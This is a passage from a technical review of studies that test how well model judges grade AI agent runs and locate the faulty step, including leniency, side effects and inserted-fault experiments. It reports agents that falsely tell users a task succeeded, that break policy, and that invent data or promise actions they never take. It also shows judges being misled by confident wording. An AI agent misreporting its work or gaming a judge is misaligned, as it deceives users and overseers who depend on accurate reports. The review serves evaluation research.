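| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% |

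No judge exceeded 70% precision overall, so at least 30% of the runs each judge passed were failures. Lù and colleagues describe this as 30% of trajectories being wrongly marked as successful, without limiting the figure to passed runs. The published rates imply that experts counted 295 successes and that the GPT-4o judge passed 351 runs, including 106 of the 811 failed runs (13%). For someone who wants to train an agent on the passed runs, 106 bad examples out of 351 is still a lot.

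The five benchmarks differ widely, and precision alone gives a misleading picture of where the GPT-4o judge was lenient:

| Benchmark | Successes, by expert label | Judge's precision | Failed runs the judge passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 37 of 64 | 95% | 2 of 27 (7%) |
| WorkArena++ | 52 of 348 | 63% | 17 of 296 (6%) |
| AssistantBench | 8 of 108 | 78% | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| VisualWebArena | 79 of 276 | 63% | 40 of 197 (20%) |
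| WebArena | 119 of 310 | 70% | 45 of 191 (24%) |

The judge's precision was far lower on WorkArena++ than on WorkArena because agents so rarely succeeded on WorkArena++. It passed about the same share of failed runs on both benchmarks. The judge was lenient on WebArena and VisualWebArena, where it passed between a fifth and a quarter of failed runs.

WebArena also allows a rough comparison between the GPT-4o judge and a human one. A second expert relabelled the runs in which GPT-4o was the agent and agreed with the first expert on 89.3% of them. The GPT-4o judge agreed with the experts less often, on about 81% of all WebArena runs.

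The GPT-4o judge was close to useless at detecting side effects. Experts found them in about 72 of the 1,106 runs, while the judge flagged roughly 860. It caught 92% of the real cases, but more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms. In the same call, the judge found repeated loops with 80% precision and 97% recall. Good performance on one question in a rubric is therefore weak evidence of good performance on the others.

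### Rules that understate success

The rule-based checks made the opposite mistake and marked about 130 of the 295 successes as failures, often over differences that don't matter. For example, one WebArena check accepts only the exact name "Acadia National Park" and fails a full sentence that contains it.

That failure comes from comparing strings, and code that inspects an application's state can do much better. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded verifier matched human verdicts on 113 of 120 desktop tasks, while a model judge with the same checklist matched 95. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where the code agreed with people 97% of the time and the judge 92%, because a single wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task.

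On AgentRewardBench, the scorer also affected which agent came out ahead:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 38.0% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 35.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 31.7% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 17.5% | 13.3% |

Experts scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL overall, while the rules scored it three points below. The judge ranked the models in the same overall order as the experts, but with a gap of less than four points between GPT-4o and Qwen. On WebArena and WorkArena++ taken separately, the judge scored Qwen above GPT-4o. Each of these reversals rests on two or three runs, so they might not hold on another sample of tasks. Llama's figures exclude VisualWebArena because the model can't read images.

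More concerning, the judge's leniency varied by agent. It raised Qwen's success rate by more than nine points and Llama's by half a point. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a re-analysis of the same data, found that the GPT-4o judge accepted from 4.7% to 17.9% of failed runs, depending on the agent. Differences in tasks could explain some of that spread, but 5 of 15 automatic scorers still had error rates that differed between agents on the same tasks, after correction for multiple tests.

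### Four kinds of judge error

Lù and colleagues read through the GPT-4o judge's mistakes and describe four common kinds. They don't report how often each occurred.

In a grounding mismatch, the agent misreads the page and the judge accepts its reading. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The Qwen agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was in the requested position. The judge, which had no screenshot, repeated the claim and passed the run.

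The agent's reasoning can also mislead the judge about what the agent has done. On a WorkArena++ task, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter and failed each time, but then wrote that it had succeeded. In its explanation, the judge credited the agent with applying the filter.

Judges sometimes make errors because they miss details in the instruction. In one case, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a graphic character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, added it to the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

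Finally, the judge may misinterpret what an action does. In one run, an agent had to find the driving time between two places in Pittsburgh. It got the answer on screen but then used the action that reports a task as impossible, so the user received no answer. The judge passed the run and cited the visible travel time.

In the energy drink and search filter cases, the judge took the agent's mistaken account as evidence. An experiment in the same paper suggests how much a judge can depend on that account. Lù and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini judge the agent's actions and reasoning but not the final page, and it reached 60.7% precision and 73.9% recall. Adding a screenshot raised those figures to only 64.5% and 78.3%. Adding both a screenshot and the page's text outline gave 62.1% precision, slightly lower than with the screenshot alone.

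This judge could therefore have reached most of its agreement with the experts without looking at the result. An honest agent's account is usually right, so a judge that believes whatever agents report will often agree with experts. Agreement rates can't distinguish that judge from one that checks the evidence. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and see whether the verdict changes.

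### Newer judges and disputed labels

Newer models have superseded every judge model in AgentRewardBench, and *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested current ones on 292 of its traces. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 had 81.1% precision and 65.2% recall, and Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.3% and 54.3%. Both exceeded the 70% precision that limited the earlier judges, and neither was as lenient. Opus 5.5 passed about 56 runs, while the experts counted 92 successes, so it now understates success much as the rules did. Detecting side effects remains hard, and Opus 5.5 had an F1 of only 30% on them.

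AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a judge distinguishes successes from failures, regardless of how strict the pass mark is. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Opus 5.5 reached 0.933, so it ordered the runs well, and a lower pass mark would recover many of the successes it missed but produce more false positives. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trained a much smaller judge for this kind of work, reports a similar 0.935 on AgentRewardBench.

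Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) saw the same shift in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* when they changed only the model inside an existing judge. On 140 web traces, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the false-positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised the share of missed successes from 24% to 44%. Kappa rose modestly, from 0.31 to 0.43.

Some of the "missed successes" may be errors in the labels, though. Rosset and colleagues sampled 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the experts had labelled successful, and considered 8 of them failures. With such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. The two teams may also define success differently. Rosset and colleagues generally count a run as a failure if the agent did something costly that nobody asked for, such as adding a warranty to a purchase, whereas AgentRewardBench records side effects under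 a separate question. Either way, rejecting those eight runs would lower a judge's measured recall even though the verdicts were defensible.

Reviewers can change their labels after seeing a machine's reasoning. In another part of their study, Rosset and colleagues had people label runs and then showed them an automatic verifier's verdict and explanation. The reviewers changed 16.6% of their outcome labels, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed failures they had overlooked, or they may have deferred to a confident explanation, and the agreement figures are consistent with both.

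### Subgoals in long computer runs

A single label for a whole run doesn't show how far the agent got. *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026) compares judges with people on much smaller units. It covers 305 desktop tasks with an average of 9.2 subgoals each, and the agent has to complete earlier subgoals before it can attempt later ones. Human annotators labelled every step by answering the same four questions as the judge. Each task took an annotator 5 to 20 hours, and the whole set contains 67,264 labels.

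The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The table compares its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" labels) with that of a second person who labelled the same steps independently.

| Question about each step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
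| Does the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising what the agent was trying to do and whether it had done it. It was much worse at recognising that something couldn't be done, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist. People marked 15.3% of subgoals as infeasible, while the judge marked only 5.1%. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning turned off, the same model marked 9.7% as infeasible and scored 67.5 on the feasibility question. A judge with this bias will tend to blame agents for failing at impossible tasks.

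Feasibility and progress were also the questions people agreed on least, and some cases are ambiguous. If a step adds a feature to a program but introduces a bug, reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether it made progress. But the human scores on both questions were above 90, so ambiguity explains only a small part of the gap.

Over a whole run, the judge got 94.1% of subgoals right, at about 80 cents per task, compared with 95.6% for the second person. The researchers considered this close enough to use the judge for ranking 14 models. But their headline score is the share of tasks on which an agent completed every feasible subgoal, so one wrong verdict can change the result for a task. With an average of 9.2 verdicts per task, the judge would get every verdict right on only 57% of tasks if its errors were independent. Errors probably cluster in the harder tasks, which would make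 the real figure higher, and some will cancel out across tasks. Still, the top five models are within three points of one another, and the judge isn't accurate enough to put them in a firm order.

### Agents that report success after failing

A judge can do well on average but badly on the runs that matter most to users. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, where an agent tells the customer that the task is done but the environment shows otherwise.

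The main data are 9,876 customer-service traces from τ²-bench, produced by eight model families. Of these, 1,730 failed the benchmark's state check. Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled", and classed 616 of the failures (36%) as false successes. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state. A single domain with 15 cases is too little evidence to show that this extra check caused the lower share.

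A hand check of 200 failures agreed with the phrase search's labels 91.5% of the time. However, the search doesn't establish that the action the agent confirmed is the one that went wrong, so it could also match an agent that correctly cancelled one order but forgot a second request.

Advani tested five judge models with five prompts each on a sample of 295 traces. None could reliably separate false successes from real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest AUROC, 0.64, and most results were between 0.48 and 0.58. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the benchmark's full task specification, which the agent never had.

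These figures look much worse than those from AgentRewardBench, but the two studies test judges on different runs. AgentRewardBench includes every kind of failure, and a judge can easily detect the ones where the agent gives up or repeats the same steps. Advani's comparison excludes runs where the agent reported failure and keeps those where it claimed success. A judge that accepts the agent's claims would do well on a set with every kind of failure and near chance on Advani's. All five judge models are also now old, and nobody has shown that current ones do as badly.

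Advani's explanation is that judges treat confident closing language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated runs with confident closings 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure, although both groups had failed. This is good evidence that wording affects verdicts, but wording can't be the whole explanation, because deleting the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. When Advani removed everything the agent had written, leaving only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, the best judge's AUROC was only 0.61. The judges were also bad at working out from the records whether the agent had made the right changes.

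A second test used AppWorld, a benchmark where coding agents operate email, payment and shopping apps. The best judge reached an AUROC of 0.54, which Advani presents as a replication. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the judges had to determine whether the agent had completed its task and all 200 runs in the sample had failed. The agent reported success in 100 of them and failure in the other 100. A perfect judge would have scored all 200 alike and got an AUROC of 0.5.

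Advani recommends replacing judges as the main monitor with a simple classifier trained on word frequencies. On τ²-bench, the classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. The paper reports that if reviewers look at the 10% of runs flagged as most suspicious, the classifier finds 72% of false successes and the best judge finds 13%. These two figures are hard to compare because the reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's test set and 45% of the judge's. Even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of the false successes in its set by flagging a tenth of the runs.

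The difference in AUROC doesn't have this problem, so the classifier is probably better on this benchmark. But it also had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same kind of task. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.7.

### Rule-breaking behind a correct end state

Advani looked for false claims in runs that had failed a benchmark. Cao and colleagues looked for violations in runs that had passed τ-bench, and found that disqualifying the runs with violations changed the ranking of the models. On the retail tasks, Mistral Large 3 beat Kimi K2 Thinking 68% to 61% on end state alone, but Kimi led 27% to 16% after runs with violations were disqualified.

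The three models broke the rules in different ways. GPT-5's most common violation was taking an action that the company's policy forbids. It also often promised an action after the customer confirmed it, but then didn't make the tool call. For Kimi, 78% of violations involved breaking or misstating the policy. Mistral often invented data, such as flight details, or got refund amounts wrong. An end-state label doesn't record any of these violations, so a judge could agree with every label and still miss them all.

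A model judge identified the violations, and Cao and colleagues checked its verdicts by hand. They reviewed all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as successes with violations and confirmed 94% to 95% of them. They also confirmed 134 of 150 randomly sampled error reports. The judge's mistakes included treating "forfeited" and "non-refundable" as different. Because these checks cover only what the judge flagged, they support its precision but don't measure how many violations it missed. The reviewers also started from the judge's claim of a violation, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

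*PROBE* (2026) compared a model judge with human labels on 207 possible policy violations, including cases that the judge had cleared. The judge reported a violation in 77% of cases and the humans in 20%. It missed only 4 real violations but raised 121 false alarms, so about three in four of its flags were wrong. The human annotators disagreed with each other only once, so vague policies probably don't explain the judge's errors. Cao and colleagues' figures are more credible because they checked the flags by hand, but another judge with another policy may not be as precise.

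Their manual review also found mistakes in τ-bench itself. Some task definitions leave out legitimate ways to help the customer, so the database check fails an agent for a valid choice while a separate written criterion accepts it. For this reason, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded benchmark failures into four groups: real agent failures, valid results that the checker rejected, broken tasks, and cases that the evidence can't settle.

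Labels of success can be wrong too. In a few τ-bench runs, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not carry out the action. These runs were labeled successes because the unchanged database happened to match the expected end state. A judge that rejected such a run because the agent had been about to make a mistake would be counted as missing a success.

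## Studies of whether judges can find the faulty step

To fix a failed run, a developer has to know which step went wrong, and finding that step is harder than judging the outcome. A model judging the outcome compares one result with what the user wanted, but to find the faulty step it has to consider every step and work out how the run would have gone if the agent had acted differently there. The error can also come long before its visible effects. An agent that misreads a number early on may repeat it in every later step, and *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this repetition as one reason that automatic methods confuse an error with its consequences.

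### The responsible step

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would turn the wrong result into a right one. Let *y*(τ) be the result of trace τ, and *y*\* the correct result. For each step *t*, imagine replacing it with a correct version and letting the run continue from there, which gives a new trace τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The steps whose correction rescues the run form the set

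*H*(τ) = { *t* : *y*(τ) ≠ *y*\* and *y*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = *y*\* }

and the responsible step is the earliest of them, *t*\* = min *H*(τ).

Suppose the ridership agent misreads the statistics page, which gives 36 million trips for 2021, 40 million for 2022 and 46 million for 2024:

| Step | What the agent does | Result if this step is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches and finds the statistics page | No change, because the step was already correct |
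| 2 | Reads the page but takes the 2021 figure, 36 million, for 2022 | "15%", which is right |
| 3 | Calculates growth from 36 to 46 million and answers "28%" | "15%", if the agent rereads the page before answering |

Here *H* = {2, 3}, so step 2 is responsible. Choosing the earliest step matters because correcting the final step can make most question-answering runs succeed, however early the mistake occurred. A judge that looks for the first appearance of the wrong answer will select step 3, although the arithmetic there is correct. To identify step 2, the judge has to compare the agent's note with the page.

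Liu and colleagues' annotators labeled the faulty step by tracing errors back through each run, without rerunning it with corrections. They agreed on the step 77.9% of the time before discussion, so even careful readers disagree about some cases.

### Outcome and step on the same traces

AgentHallu contains 693 traces from seven agent systems, 443 with a wrong result and 250 with a right one. The traces average 7.6 steps. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that ended without a proper answer, because those failures are easy to spot. They then gave 13 models the request and the full trace, and asked each whether the result was wrong and, if so, which step was responsible.

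| Judge | Outcome (F1) | Responsible step | Responsible step, tool-use errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.6% | 41.1% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.3% | 36.3% | 15.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 35.0% | 3.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.6% | 33.4% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 32.7% | 4.9% |
| Eight open-weight models, average | 45.8% | 10.9% | 6.3% |
| Random guessing | 48.5% | 8.7% | 7.2% |

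GPT-5 was the best of the five proprietary models at judging outcomes and the worst at finding the faulty step. The step score covers only faulty traces, and a judge that passes one of them also gets the step wrong. The score therefore combines failures to notice an error with failures to locate it.

Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The proprietary models averaged 11.6% on them, though the wording of the paper's abstract makes this look like the best model's score. The category includes wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and missing calls. Liu and colleagues suggest that judges struggle to track the environment's state as the agent changes it. A missing call is also hard to locate because it leaves no record of its own.

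GPT-5's accuracy fell from 40.3% on traces of up to five steps to 23.9% on traces of 11 or more. Some of that fall is expected because longer traces have more steps to choose from. A random guess would be right at least one time in five on the short traces and at most one time in eleven on the long ones, so GPT-5 was still well above chance on long traces. The long traces may also come from harder tasks, since the researchers grouped existing runs by length and didn't lengthen any.

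GPT-5's score for finding the faulty step rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it received the trace one step at a time. This was above the best score in the table, but it took more than three times as many tokens. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the earlier study that AgentHallu's definition builds on, found the same advantage and attributed it to models having difficulty retrieving details from long inputs. With step-by-step reading, GPT-5's score for outcome verdicts dropped slightly to 68.5%.

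These scores shouldn't be taken as estimates of how the judges would do on ordinary traffic. Before annotation, Liu and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B label every trace, then removed the traces on which all four fully agreed, so at least one of the four was wrong on every trace that remained. This removed easy cases, and the same judges would probably do better on an unfiltered sample. The filtering may also have put those four models at a slight disadvantage against Claude, which wasn't used for it.

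### Finding every error in a long trace

AgentHallu has one responsible step per faulty run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets the broader task of listing every error in a trace with its location and type. Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging marked 841 errors in 148 traces. Most traces come from a research agent answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark of web research tasks. The rest come from a coding agent fixing bugs from SWE-bench, and the researchers added constraints to its instructions to provoke mistakes.

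TRAIL sorts errors into three broad areas:

- **Reasoning errors** include invented facts, misread tool outputs, badly formatted outputs and ignored instructions.
- **Planning and coordination errors** include drifting from the goal, losing earlier context and repeating tool calls needlessly.
- **System execution errors** include failed logins, rate limits and timeouts.

Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the total, while system errors are rare.

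The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18.3% on the GAIA traces and 5.0% on the SWE-bench traces. For the joint score, both the location and the category had to match an annotation. Deshpande and colleagues report a combined figure of 11%, roughly the unweighted average of the two. Weighting by the number of traces would give about 15%. Gemini scored 54.6% on GAIA for location alone, so much of its low joint score there came from choosing a different category from the one in the annotation.

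The SWE-bench traces average over 600,000 tokens, which was too long for three of the eight models tested to process. When traces did fit, scores fell as the traces got longer.

Later models did no better when they read the whole trace at once. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026) tested three of them, leaving out traces that were too long. They then used one of the three, GPT-5.4, in an evaluation system built by their employer, Deepchecks. The system judges each span separately and adds a few checks of the agent's overall behaviour.

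| Judge | Joint score, GAIA | Joint score, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace | 14.6% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, whole trace | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole trace | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4, span by span | 61.6% | 63.8% |

The exclusions removed up to 29% of the SWE-bench traces, which should have made the task easier for the newer models. All three have since been superseded, but the last row suggests that how a judge receives a trace can matter more than which model is judging.

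The size of that improvement is less certain. Madvil and colleagues define localisation and joint accuracy as shares of the errors a judge reports, so missed errors don't lower its score. The whole-trace scores are also suspiciously low. TRAIL's annotators marked errors in 383 of the 977 GAIA spans, so a span picked at random should contain an error about 39% of the time, yet GPT-5.4 scored 29%. A judge can do worse than chance if it copies span IDs incorrectly or names the span next to the right one. Either mistake would be a smaller problem for a developer than failing to notice the error, and judging one span at a time avoids both.

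The labels are part of the problem, because even a perfect judge couldn't match some of them consistently. Madvil and colleagues describe a trace in which the agent repeatedly sent malformed arguments to a page-scrolling tool. The annotators assigned the error to the tool's span for two steps and to the model's span for the next two, although the cause was the same. In another trace, they gave one skipped search two labels, "Goal Deviation" and "Instruction Non-compliance".

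### How 86% fits with 11%

In October 2025, a team led by Snowflake reported a far higher score on part of the same data. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent’s GPA?*, replace the single judge with several specialised ones. The name stands for Goal-Plan-Action, and the framework has five metrics:

- **Goal Fulfillment:** whether the outcome meets the user's goal.
- **Logical Consistency:** whether each step follows from earlier context and instructions.
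- **Execution Efficiency:** whether the agent avoided redundant or wasted steps.
- **Plan Quality:** whether the plan suited the goal.
- **Plan Adherence:** whether the agent followed its plan.

Two more judges check which tools the agent chose and how it called them. On 59 test traces with 281 annotated errors, the judges together located 241 (86%), while a judge using the prompt from TRAIL located 138 (49%).

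The gap between 86% and TRAIL's 11% looks like a contradiction, but the two figures measure different things:

| | TRAIL's 11% | Agent GPA's 86% |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | GAIA and SWE-bench | A held-out half of the GAIA traces |
| Input | Raw logs | Logs with repeated messages removed |
| Judges | One judge for every kind of error | Specialised judges, with a hit by any of them counted |
| Prompt | The error categories | A description of the agent, one or two labelled examples and separate instructions for each judge |
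| A hit requires | The right location and category | The right location |
| Matching | Against annotated spans and categories | By people who checked whether a judge had cited each annotated error |
| Percentage of | Errors the judge reported | Errors the annotators marked |

With the TRAIL prompt, an ordinary single judge located 138 errors (49%) under Jia and colleagues' rules and on their choice of traces. Much of the gap between 11% and 86% is therefore not due to specialised judges. Even the 49% depends on the prompt. Without a description of how the agent was built, the same judge located only 87 errors (31%).

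The remaining rise, from 49% to 86%, is better evidence for the framework because both figures come from the same 281 errors. But the specialised judges also had labelled examples and several chances to find each error. A team could learn how much specialisation contributes by giving the single judge the same examples and running it several times.

A more serious gap is that the 86% doesn't account for false alarms. If the judges had flagged every step in every trace, they would have located all 281 errors. Jia and colleagues publish a precision figure for each judge, but the underlying counts add up to exactly 281, so this precision measures how often a judge flagged an annotated error that was another judge's responsibility, not how often it flagged a sound step. The study is good evidence that specialised judges miss few errors, but it doesn't show how much work a developer would have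 to do to separate real errors from false alarms.

The individual results also show that a judge can notice an error without locating it. The tool-calling judge caught 97% of the errors in its area but gave the right location for only 41%, which is consistent with the difficulty AgentHallu found with tool use.

### Rating every step

Some developers want a rating for every step, for instance to reward good steps when training an agent. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people rate 8,509 steps in 1,000 traces. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helps, 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. The 0 is for exploration, such as trying a valid web address that turns out to be dead. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent fixes the mistake or moves on to something unrelated.

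The best of 20 models, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on, matched 81.6% of the human ratings. Based on the published shares of each rating, a judge that rated every step +1 would have matched about 63%, and several of the smaller models matched fewer. The same Gemini model correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of traces.

The rule for passing errors forward explains part of the difference between the two scores. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 10 and never recovers. A judge that first notices the problem at step 5 rates nine of the ten steps correctly but still misidentifies the first error. The 65.8% also comes from more lenient scoring than AgentHallu's 41.1%, because a judge gets credit for reporting no errors in an error-free trace. About half of the traces ended in success, and many of those probably contain no error.

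Fan and colleagues found that judges are biased towards +1, much as the early outcome judges were biased towards "success". Neutral steps were the hardest to recognise and often received a +1. The value of an exploratory step may only become clear later, when the agent uses or ignores what it found.

### Whether the run has a faulty step at all

All this work assumes that failed runs contain a faulty step for the labels to identify. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this assumption by replaying 596 failed customer-service runs from τ-bench. After each change the agent made to the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required end state. Only 66 failures (11.1%) contained a step that made that end state unreachable. In the others, the agent typically stopped too early or handed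 the customer to a human while success was still possible.

Naagarajan and Streif's test is stricter than AgentHallu's definition. The misread ridership figure wouldn't count, since the agent could have gone back to the page at any time before it answered. For runs without a decisive step, they labeled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at or near the end. A rule that always names the last step was therefore right on 67%, 88% and 96% of failures in three of their test sets. GPT-4o did worse than the rule on all three because it tended to choose an early cause.

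On one of those sets, another judge, Mistral Small, rose from 41% to 85% when the researchers told it to treat the give-up point as decisive. Most of its apparent errors there came from a different definition of "decisive". The prompt matters less where harmful actions are common, and their frequency varies widely. Replay found a decisive step in 2% of one agent's retail failures but in 87% of another agent's telecom failures on τ²-bench.

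Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a judge outperforms the best rule that uses only a step's position. This would change how some published results are interpreted. On one half of the benchmark from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, reported scores range from 12.5% to 51.6%, while always naming the first step scores 15.9%. The best systems clearly use the content of the trace, but the weakest do no better than a rule that ignores it.

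Many traces also contain several errors. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one erroneous span in 81% of the TRAIL traces they examined, with an average of four. If two errors are each enough to spoil a result, correcting only the earlier one won't fix it. Under AgentHallu's definition, the faulty step may then be the later error, or no step before the final answer may qualify, although a developer would want to know about both errors.

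### Near misses and natural failures

Exact-step scores can understate how useful a judge is to someone debugging by hand. *TrajAudit* (2026), a system for diagnosing failed coding agents, found the exact step in 40% to 56% of cases, depending on the model it used, and came within three steps in 62% to 71%. A judge can also locate an error without explaining it correctly. Of the models tested in *TrajAudit*, Gemini 3.1 Pro located errors best but explained them correctly less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (46% against 53%).

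Near misses are less useful for automatic intervention, because a warning that comes after the error may be too late. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) therefore reports two relaxed scores. Its system picked a step within five steps of the faulty one 73% of the time, but picked the faulty step or one up to three steps earlier only 50% of the time. A direct prompt, run 40 times with a majority vote, did worse than the system despite using slightly more tokens, finding the exact step in just under 30% of cases.

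Duan and colleagues trained a small ranking model on labelled failures instead of prompting a judge. It found the exact faulty step in 27.1% of natural failures from the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), compared with 90.9% on traces where researchers had inserted the fault. The natural failures have about 27 candidate steps and the traces with inserted faults have about six, so length probably explains part of the difference. Inserted faults may also differ from the surrounding text in ways a ranking model can learn, while natural errors often read like the correct steps around them.

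## Experiments that insert known faults into traces

To insert a fault, a researcher makes one known change to a correct run, then gives both versions to the judge. The researcher already knows which version is faulty and at which step, so the reference label doesn't depend on annotators. Because the versions differ only in that change, any systematic difference between the verdicts comes from it.

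For about fifty years, software engineers have checked test suites by planting a small bug in a working program and seeing whether the tests catch it, a method called mutation testing. Mohammadi applied the same idea to judges of agent traces in September 2026.

### A simulated refund desk

The software from that study, trajectory-judge, simulates the refund desk of an online shop. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure, which requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and check eligibility. It must then either refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and send a reply that states only what its observations support. The simulated payment system will pay a refund even if the agent never checked eligibility, as a real one might. If it blocked those refunds, a skipped check would always show up as a failed refund.

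A fixed script that follows the procedure produces the correct runs. To create a faulty run, a program edits one step of a correct run and replays the tool calls, so every observation still comes from the simulation. The test set has 400 traces, with 100 correct runs and 50 faulty runs for each of six faults.

The main judge model, used in two setups, was Qwen2.5 14B, a small open-weight model. The reply-only judge read the request and the agent's final reply and decided whether the reply resolved the request. The step-checking judge read the whole trace, with instructions to compare each step with the procedure.

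### Paired discrimination

A judge can reach 100% recall on faulty runs by flagging everything, so Mohammadi subtracts its flag rate on the clean originals of the same runs. The result is paired discrimination:

Δ = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean originals flagged)

In terms of pairs, Δ = (*b*₁₀ − *b*₀₁) / *n*, where *n* is the number of pairs, *b*₁₀ is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and *b*₀₁ is the number in which it flags only the clean one. A perfect judge scores 1, while one that flags everything or flags at random scores about 0.

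| Fault | Reply changed? | Reply-only judge: recall (Δ) | Step-checking judge: recall (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% (0.00) | 100% (1.00) |
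| Stops early and sends a holding message | Yes | 100% (0.66) | 96% (0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% (0.16) | 18% (0.18) |

The reply-only judge flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs, although its prompt stated that not seeing the steps was no evidence of a fault. The step-checking judge flagged none, but with only 100 clean runs, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. A rate that high would matter in ordinary traffic, where faults are rare.

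The zeros in the third column follow from the design. Let *V*(τ) be the judge's view of a faulty run τ, and *V*(τ₀) its view of the clean original. If the judge has no other source of information, its chance of flagging a run depends only on the view. When *V*(τ) = *V*(τ₀), the two chances are equal, so the expected value of Δ is zero. A judge whose answers vary at random may give different verdicts on one pair, but the differences average out. This doesn't apply to a judge that can query the database itself.

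Recall still reached 76% on these undetectable faults because the judge tended to flag refunds in general. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund, but only 10 of the 66 that ended in an escalation. Two of the faults can occur only in refund cases, so they had the highest recall. A reader who saw only the recall column might conclude that the judge was fairly good at detecting unauthorised refunds, although it had no information about them.

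Sorting the faults by seriousness doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome, such as an incorrect refund, and 45% of those that left the outcome correct. The paired figures are only 0.39 and 0.05. In more than half of the wrong-outcome runs that the judge flagged, the reply was identical to the one in the clean run.

Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only prompt in October with the same model weights but a newer version of the software that runs them, recall on the four faults that left replies unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both runs.

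### What the judge sees and what it has to do

The two setups differ in both what the judge sees and the instructions it gets, so either could explain the gap between them. In October, Mohammadi tested all four combinations of view and instructions, with predictions published beforehand and every clean original trace included.

| Judge's view | Instruction | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
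|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | Judge the reply | 23% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Reply only | Check each step | 16% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Every step | Check each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

No instruction could make up for steps the judge couldn't see. When it could see every step, the instruction affected whether it caught the subtler faults. When told to assess only the reply, the judge still caught all 100 refunds that skipped the check or paid the wrong amount, but it caught 32 of the 50 invented product codes and only 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. When told to check each step, it caught them all.

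### Promises the agent never kept

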